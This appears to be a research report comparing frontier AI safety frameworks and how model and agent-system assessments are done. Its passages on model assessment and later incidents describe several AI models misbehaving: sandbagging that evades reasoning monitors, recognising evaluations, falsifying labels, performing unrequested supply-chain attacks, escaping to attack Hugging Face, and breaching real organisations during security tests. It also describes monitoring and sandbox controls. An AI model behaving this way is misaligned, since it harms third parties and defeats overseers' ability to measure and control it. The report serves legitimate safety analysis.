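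The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. The table compares the three frameworks.

| Framework | What prompts an assessment | What the threshold describes | Where the safeguards apply | Internal use | Groups of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
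| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A regular report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable public model or significantly riskier internal one | Mainly abilities, but in two cases also access, reliance or the pace of research | Products, stored weights and internal development | Covered where misalignment or research risks significantly exceed those already analysed | No separate threshold |
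| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new or changed deployment that might reach a threshold not already dealt with | Abilities of a model or an agentic system | Deployment, and at Critical also development | Covers significant internal agents that substantially extend the frontier of capability | No separate category |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Early-warning tests of frontier models | Abilities of a model | Stored weights and deployment | Covers large-scale internal deployment for some capability levels | No separate level |

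Safety frameworks and official rules commonly apply thresholds to the model and safeguards to its deployment. This approach fits weapons and cyberattacks fairly well, but less well when the danger comes from what AI systems do on their own inside an organisation.

### Thresholds that depend on more than the model

Anthropic's policy is organised mostly around models, but its threshold for misaligned AI applies to agent systems. Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", and usage is a large part of this threshold. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals and hide what they are doing. The same model could therefore be below the threshold at the pump company and above it at Anthropic, where it might interfere with the training of its successors. Anthropic expects the threshold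 to apply first inside major AI companies.

The threshold for automated research is broader still. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (defined as within a factor of five). This would presumably take many copies of a model working at once, but Anthropic sets no separate test for how the copies would work together.

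The threshold is also met if AI research speeds up enough. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If more computing power and better algorithms each contribute a factor of 3 in a normal year, that year's progress is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. A steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

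This pace is a property of a research programme, including its staff, computers and several generations of models, not of a single model. The difference became important in November 2026, when, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, Anthropic had put its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold in the model's system card, the document that reports its test results, while calling the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true. But a customer who read only the system card would not learn that the developer had crossed one of its own thresholds.

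The determination is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Anthropic's policy. Some commitments, including mandatory outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, apply when a model is "highly capable", which Anthropic defines as crossing the automated-research threshold. If the company has met the threshold but no current model has crossed it, it is unclear which model the commitments apply to. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still evaluating the implications.

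Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts accused OpenAI in February of omitting required safeguards against misalignment after GPT-5.3-Codex reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that the model had not demonstrated this ability. The models in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face reportedly ran on their own for days. Long-range autonomy depends partly on the harness, so a developer's tests can rule it out only for harnesses like those it tried.

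### What Anthropic's Risk Reports cover

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the risks of Anthropic's "models and actions" as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Earlier, the policy tied assessment to the growth of individual models and required a comprehensive round whenever a measure of training effort had increased fourfold or six months of later improvements had accumulated.

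Anthropic's reports must cover every publicly deployed model. They must also cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that it could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each threat, the company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, treats this overall assessment as the part of the reports that goes beyond system cards.

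The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) depends on the company's controls as well as on its models. The report claims, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The controls include automated monitoring of internal use, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The report also judges catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers in external use to be unlikely compared with harm from internal use. If that is right, assessing a model only when it goes on sale is too late for most of this risk.

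The unit therefore moves part of the way from the single model to the company. Anthropic still collects evidence model by model, grouping similar models to avoid repetition, and it can leave out internal models that it judges to add no significant risk. The reports must cover the threats behind the four thresholds, but need not cover smaller harms that add up across thousands of customers. The pump company would learn from a report how its supplier controls the supplier's own agents, but would learn little about whether its own €5,000 limit works.

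The policy also provides for an "ecosystem analysis", in which the ecosystem consists of AI developers. Anthropic has to write this analysis when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to that risk. The analysis compares Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors. It does not cover how the pump company's agent and its suppliers' agents affect one another.

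Anthropic adopted this approach because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. As GovAI notes, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and turned some of the strongest protections into recommendations for the whole industry. The danger of this reasoning is that every developer could call its own contribution to risk small while the total kept growing. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, and by requiring its board and an oversight trust to approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on comparison with other developers.

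METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested part of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), using a private version and other unpublished data. It agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic's public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR derived a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. An outsider with only the public version could not have known how close the models were to it.

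### From release to training

In 2026, OpenAI moved its assessments to an earlier point in a model's life. On 20 July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught them. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions before restoring limited access.

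The attack on Hugging Face led to larger changes. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable, and promised stronger safeguards at every stage of training. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. It also reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and had made a new form of monitoring, which requires roughly 20% more computing, mandatory for its most capable training runs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training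 strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The model can use tools and take actions throughout this process, months before the company sells it.

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

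Under this proposal, the unit is the training run. The model keeps changing during the run, and the documentation has to cover a good deal besides the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines:

- Developers should attack their own sandboxes and research infrastructure with partly trained models, to find gaps before a later model does.
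- They should also test every service that the model could touch during training, such as a stored copy of web pages.
- A live monitoring system should be able to alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.
- Records of what agents did should go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

This comes close to assessing an agent system, with the developer as the organisation that operates it. But the September guidelines stop at training and do not cover internal or external deployment.

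OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. The reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for both the model's capabilities and its access. During research, when OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring and allows no live internet access. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains access.

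The November account also describes a test of several agents together. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their limits or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. This shows whether isolation holds, but it is less informative about harm from agents that are allowed to communicate, such as the pump company's three agents.

A further OpenAI proposal returns to the bare model. The Greek news site InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set threshold. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, in combination with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (short pieces of text),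 it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. Lower values mean better prediction.

This formula includes no harness, tool or safeguard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It would presumably also miss improvements from a better harness. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because those values come from its internal code. Perplexity could still give an early sign that a new model needs closer study, but it would be a poor measure of what an agent can do with a payment service.

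Developers also choose a unit when they decide what to pause. OpenAI paused training runs, whereas Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would pause the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause on general release does not by itself stop a company from using a model internally, which is a significant limit given where the August Risk Report places the larger risk. According to InfoCom, Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a measure that applies to training rather than release.

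### Should the model be the trigger?

The best reason for making the model's abilities the trigger is that its weights could be stolen. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument about two routes to harm from weapons, through their products and through stolen weights. A thief gets the model's abilities without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, so the developer has to know what the weights could do in somebody else's harness.

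Testing the model is also practical, because a developer can do it before knowing who will deploy the model, and one set of tests can inform thousands of deployments. Anthropic says it limits its research evaluations to AI development partly because progress there is easier to assess than in fields such as energy or weapons.

Critics can answer that a model's ability is hard to establish. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its own practice in 2024, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of substantially understating ability was low. In February 2026 it wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

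A more basic objection is that severe harm may not require exceptional ability. DeepMind's outside reviewers illustrated this with the Knight Capital losses described earlier. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports them, because the model's persistence in real use exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. A trigger based on the model alone is sensible for misuse of stolen weights, but for an agent that acts inside a company, the trigger also has to include access and oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved in that direction for their own internal use, but neither does an equivalent assessment for each customer.

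### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 and also uses the model to define its scope. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The law places its main duties on large developers of such models, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

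The law covers more than a model's release. It recognizes catastrophic risk from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, and it requires the framework to address internal use, including the possibility that a model circumvents oversight. But its definition of catastrophic risk requires a *single incident* that involves a frontier model and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The buying panic over pump seals would probably not qualify, because the agents could be running on smaller models and the losses would be spread over many separate purchases. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also regulates the developers of frontier models. The pump company has no duties as a developer under either law because it did not train a frontier model.

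Developers handle these duties partly in separate documents. Anthropic deliberately uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense in its policy and addresses SB 53's definition elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both SB 53 and the EU's rules on models with systemic risk. Its process applies to externally deployed models, and to internally deployed ones only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight. This is narrower than the reviews at every stage that OpenAI described in November. Anyone relying on an OpenAI assessment of an internal model should therefore check which document OpenAI applied.

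### Official guidance for agents

Guidance on AI agents puts more of the work on the organisations that deploy them. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which applies both to organisations that build their own agents and to those that buy them. Under the framework, these organisations should choose suitable tasks for agents, limit the tools and data each agent can reach, decide which actions need human approval, test agents before deployment and monitor them afterwards.

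For the pump company, this means examining the spending limit, the clerk and the payment service, none of which appears in a developer's threshold. The Singapore guidance also extends testing to groups of agents, because together they can behave in ways that separate tests don't reveal. The company would have to run its stock, purchasing and invoice agents together and see, for instance, whether any of them catches an order for ten times as many seals as it needs. It could test its suppliers' agents this way only if the suppliers agreed to take part.

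In the US, NIST has so far done less. Its 2026 request for comment is about agent systems, but it collects views and evidence and does not explain how to carry out an assessment. An American company in the pump company's position could voluntarily adopt the Singapore framework, while its model developer would continue to assess the model under different rules.

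## Assessing the model

Developers assess a model mostly before release, when nobody knows everywhere it will run. The pump company will not do this assessment itself, because it lacks the access that the developer gives its staff and selected outside testers, who can test the model with its safeguards off. But the company must read the results and decide how far they apply to the purchasing agent.

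### From a harm to a conclusion

The assessor first chooses a harm and works out which capabilities a model would need to contribute to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a worked example for biological weapons. At the lower of its two thresholds, the concern is that Astra could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory work is one of the main obstacles for novices, especially the practical know-how that people rarely write down. It therefore chose four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. If the hypothesis is wrong, these tests could miss the danger even if OpenAI runs them perfectly.

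The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. Testers try different prompts, tools and harnesses and give the model more time. They also have to get past its safety training, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. For the four laboratory tests, OpenAI therefore calculated a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI based its thresholds on the performance of human experts.

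| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The adjustment changed the result of the third test. That test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or evasive answers, and 6 wrong ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, excludes refusals instead. The third score would then be 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both methods put Astra above the threshold on this test, but they could disagree on a test with more refusals, so a reader needs to know which one the assessor used.

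The assessor then compares the scores with the threshold. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as having reached the High level in biology. OpenAI added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

A score below the threshold needs a safety margin, because somebody may later get more out of the model than the testers did. Let M be the best score in the assessment, T the threshold, and Δ an allowance for improvement through better harnesses, more computing power or further training. The assessor can conclude that the model is below the threshold only if

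M + Δ < T

OpenAI's tests for the higher biological threshold show how much the margin can vary. One test involves predicting how mutations change a protein's function. Astra's best result was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, so the conclusion holds for any Δ below 0.20. Another involves predicting how well altered viral shells package their contents. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, a margin of only 0.072. The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI calls both preliminary, and it set the first after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

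Scores can also be too high. Astra got full marks on a public test of cyberattack skills even at its lowest reasoning setting, and OpenAI suspects that the model had memorized old vulnerabilities from its training data. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from vulnerabilities made public after the model's knowledge cutoff. In a biology test, some earlier versions of the model inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name that the testers had left visible. OpenAI is retiring that test.

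Finally, the assessor states a conclusion, which can be "reached", "not reached" or "cannot rule out". Developers have begun to use the third. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Less than four weeks later, it confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. "Cannot rule out" is useful because a developer can strengthen its safeguards without waiting for the last test.

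### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The biology tests are capability tests, in which assessors want the model to succeed and so remove obstacles. A single success can be enough to show that the model has the ability. A propensity test measures how often a model does something harmful that nobody asked for. It needs many runs, because the result is a rate. Assessors should also stay close to ordinary use, since pushing the model towards the harmful act would produce the behaviour the test is meant to count.

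OpenAI, for example, replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation as it was, had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn, and used another model to simulate the tools. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour, such as using a password without permission, in 34 tasks for Astra (about 0.063%) and 73 for Sol. At Astra's rate, a company that gave its agent 1,000 tasks a day would have four or five such incidents a week. The pump company can't assume this rate because buying seals is quite different from writing software at OpenAI.

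A model that never fails in testing may still have a low rate of failure. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, a common upper limit for the rate when testers have seen no failures. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated data-labelling task. Apollo found no false labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. By this limit, the true rate in such runs could still be as high as 1.5 in 10,000.

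The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test. Apollo found mentions of being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly because of this and partly because it had only three days, Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

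A model could also spoil a capability test by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can sandbag but not whether it tends to. The result still weakens any inference from a low score to a lack of capability, because that inference assumes that the model tried.

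### The case for starting with the model

One assessment before release can inform every later deployment, and the developer can act on the results by retraining the model or withholding it. Few of the companies that pay to use the model would have the experts to test it for dangerous biological knowledge.

The strongest reason is an argument about upper limits. Let C(m, h) be the most that model m can do in harness h. Suppose specialists build the best harness they can, h*, and the model still falls short of the threshold:

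C(m, h*) < T

If every harness anyone later builds is weaker than h*, then C(m, h) ≤ C(m, h*) for all of them, and no deployment will reach the threshold. The pump company's agent has an email account, a browser and a payment service, and nobody at the company is trying to make it design a virus. If specialists couldn't get the model to design one after weeks of trying, the company's agent is very unlikely to do so. The company could then leave that harm out of its assessment and concentrate on invoices.

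This argument applies only to abilities. A harness that makes a model more capable does not necessarily bring out its worst tendencies, and a weaker harness with vague instructions may bring out more of them. The argument also does not help with harms that require little ability, such as paying a forged invoice.

Even for dangerous abilities, the argument assumes that the testers' harness is at least as good as later ones and that the model acts alone.

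### One model, two scores

The first assumption is hard to satisfy because a model is always scored together with a harness. Even in a multiple-choice test, some program has to present the question, set how long the model may reason and extract an answer. In tasks with many steps, the harness also determines what information the model keeps from earlier steps.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the benchmark on the same day in September 2026.

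The difference came from two harnesses. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes them in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only what the model writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work. OpenAI designed Astra to work with both preserved reasoning and compaction.

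The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%. Comparing scores at the same setting isolates the effect of the harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
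| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The reasoning setting changed the score by as much as 45 points within the Standard harness and by about 3 within the Provider Adapter. The higher headline score also cost less to obtain, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so an assessor could not have predicted it by asking how much more an attacker might spend.

ARC Prize treats both scores as valid and will publish both from now on. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison of models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. An assessor who needs an upper limit should use the Provider Adapter score, because customers and attackers won't restrict themselves to the Standard harness.

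About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings were retained reasoning and compaction. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, while Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's harness.

Mixing up harnesses can also distort comparisons between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times as high as Sol.

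If an assessor had tested Astra only in the Standard harness, at maximum effort, and added a margin of 20 points, the estimated upper limit would have been 82.7%, about 17 points too low on the day of release. Memory between turns probably matters more in these games than in a test of factual knowledge, so the error would often be smaller elsewhere. But the assessor would need evidence for that in each case.

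Evaluators generally describe their results as lower limits on a model's ability. OpenAI's system card describes its capability tests this way and lists longer runs, further training and different harnesses as ways to get more out of the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that raising the cap on computing power during a test changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A lower limit can show that a model has reached a threshold, but showing that it has not requires an upper limit, which the assessor has to argue for from the quality of the elicitation and the size of the margin below the threshold. The Code of Practice helps by requiring a harness that matches what expected users and relevant attackers would use, but this covers only the harnesses people can foresee.

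The second assumption, that the model acts alone, has been in doubt since 2024, when researchers showed that people could combine individually safe models to do harm that none of the models would do by itself. A person can also supply what a model lacks. An upper limit for one model therefore doesn't carry over to a group that combines it with people or other models.

### How much the model matters

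Two AISI experiments are good evidence that the model still matters, even though the harness can change a score so much.

The first was a capability test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Given the same network and the same goal, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

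The experiment is less informative about the danger to a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that made the task easier, including the absence of human defenders and a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI's safeguards were also off. However, AISI thought that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate the danger, and nobody knows by how much.

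AISI based the second experiment, a propensity test, on an incident in which agents with live internet access had acted against real people and organisations. It gave each model a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The harmful action was to attack software outside the exercise, which nobody had asked the model to do.

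In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI began most runs with a summary of earlier work, like those a long-running agent receives through compaction. This placed Astra in the middle of a long task without running the whole task first. A second model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the environment and could return to an earlier point if Astra noticed a mistake in the simulation. AISI ran each starting situation five times, with a limit of 200 turns, and normally set reasoning effort to the maximum. Other language models simulated every tool, so Astra had no access to real systems.

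Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, Astra completed the unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI considered the main limitation to be that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Even so, the difference between Astra and Sol is large enough that a deployer should not assume one model will behave like another in the same harness.

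The instructions also mattered. In an earlier set of AISI results, included in OpenAI's system card, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. That is a 30-fold drop, whereas the rates for Astra and Sol differed by a factor of less than 5. The comparison is rough, because it's unclear why the earlier 12% is so much lower than the later 29.2%. But it's encouraging for the pump company, because the company writes its agent's instructions.

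OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in the replayed coding tasks. In Apollo's data-labelling task, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. A buyer who had read only these results would have chosen Astra as the better-behaved model, which could have been a mistake for difficult cybersecurity work.

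One possible explanation is that AISI's figure combines willingness with ability. The rate of completed attacks is

P(completes) = P(tries) × P(succeeds | tries)

and a more capable model can have a higher rate simply because it succeeds more often. A later AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), provides some support. It put several models through similar simulations and examined why some had stopped before completing an attack. Some reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the exercise, while others reasoned that it would run into practical barriers. A model that stops only because of practical barriers may go ahead once its abilities improve. The study warns that these stated reasons were sometimes hard to interpret. It also notes that Claude Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could process, so longer tests might have produced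 higher rates for that model. A propensity test therefore needs good elicitation too, at least enough that the model could finish what it starts.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that developers and regulators were wrong to treat safety as a property of the model, because whether an output is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. Their best-known example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to obtain money or passwords. A model asked for a persuasive business email can't tell whether the request comes from a marketing department or a criminal, since the text may be the same in both cases. Training the model to refuse would also block the marketing department. They concluded that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, for example in email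 filters. They still saw a use for testing models, as an early warning of what attackers might soon be able to do.

The forged invoice fits their argument well. An email asking the pump company to use a new bank account might be genuine, and testing the model cannot show whether it is. A payment service that checks account details could stop the fraud whoever wrote the email.

However, a developer can address some dangers only at the model level. Published weights, like stolen ones, run without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and the developer can't recall the copies. Before publishing, it therefore has to build any protections into the weights and decide whether the model is too dangerous to release.

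Safeguards built into a model's weights may not last either. In October 2026 AISI reported on an attempt to make open protein models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. The filtering worked and affected little else, but it might not survive fine-tuning (further training by whoever downloads the model). Testers should therefore include fine-tuning when they assess the capabilities of a model intended for publication.

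Narayanan and Kapoor are right that "safe" is too broad a word for a model, but a narrower claim, that a named version could not do a particular thing under stated conditions, can still be correct and useful. Their phishing example concerns people who misuse a model. In AISI's simulation, however, a model took a harmful course by itself, and the choice of model made a measurable difference.

### What a deployer needs to know

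To rely on such a claim, the pump company has to be able to compare the test conditions with its own. A model assessment should therefore state:

- **The version.** OpenAI tested several versions of Astra, including near-final and helpful-only ones (which don't refuse dangerous requests). A deployer needs to know which results belong to the version on sale.
- **The harm and the threshold.** This includes the reasoning that connects the tests to the harm, such as OpenAI's hypothesis about laboratory skills.
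- **The harness.** The tools, the memory between steps, the reasoning effort, the budget and the number of attempts can all change the score.
- **The safeguards.** A rate that testers measured with classifiers off may overstate the risk for a customer whose classifiers are on, and a rate with classifiers on says little about stolen weights.
- **The kind of result.** Capability results should come with the treatment of refusals. Propensity results should come with the wording of the instructions, the number of runs and any signs that the model recognised the test.
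- **The margin and its expiry.** The developer should say how much improvement its conclusion can withstand, and which changes would require a new test.

The last item matters even when the model stays the same. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and by the end of the month had added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents it built on Astra.

Suppose the developer of the pump company's model reports that the model could not carry out a serious cyberattack. The testers turned the safeguards off, preserved the model's reasoning between steps and gave it far more computing power than the purchasing agent uses. They also assumed that the model would work alone. The company's own harness is weaker than the testers', so it can be fairly confident that the model could not carry out such an attack alone. But the purchasing agent takes orders from the stock agent, so the company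 should ask the developer whether it has tested the model together with others. The report also doesn't cover forged invoices, so the company will have to test for those itself.

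## Assessing one deployed agent system

To find out whether its purchasing agent would pay a forged invoice, the pump company has to assess the agent system as it runs every day, including its instructions, payment service, spending limit and clerk. The company must list the system's parts, state its purpose and surroundings, look for hazards, test the system in its working state, and record which later changes would invalidate the result.

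### The inventory

The inventory should be complete enough for someone else to rebuild the system from it. Assessors should also check each entry against the running system, because design documents go out of date.

| Part | What to record for the purchasing agent | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and its settings, such as reasoning effort | Read the version number in the logs of real orders |
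| Prompts | The full standing instructions, including what the agent must not do | Copy them from the running system |
| Tools | Every function of the email account, browser and payment service | Look for functions nobody meant to use, such as adding a new payee |
| Permissions | The €5,000 limit, whether it applies to a payment, an order or a day, and which software enforces it | Try to pay €5,001 from a test account |
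| Memory | What the agent keeps from one order to the next, and who can add to it | Read the stored notes |
| Safeguards | Filters and alerts, and who receives the alerts | Set one off and time the response |
| Human approval | What the clerk sees, how many requests arrive each day, and who stands in | Watch a day of approvals |

Even the first entry can be wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies hazard analysis to an AI tool for safety engineers. The hazards it lists include unlogged model calls and documents produced by different model versions without notice. If the pump company's software always requests the developer's newest version, the company could test one model on Monday and run another on Friday.

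The company then describes the specific conditions in which the agent should behave properly. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes borrowing this kind of description, called an "operational design domain", from automated driving. The purchasing agent's domain might be orders for spare parts, in euros, from approved suppliers, on days when the clerk or a stand-in is at work. A new supplier or an invoice in dollars would be outside the domain, and the company has to decide what the agent does in such cases. Khlaaf argues that without such limits, a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can evaluate its risk.

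### What happens when an entry is false

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents that began with a false description of a test environment. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had been running capture-the-flag exercises, in which Anthropic's models searched a simulated network for a hidden piece of data. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look. The machines did have internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

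Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes the disclosure on his blog, notes that four of the six affected the same organisation. In those four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

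SecurityWeek reports that the first count omitted a fourth incident, from January, because the review had missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts to find all four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

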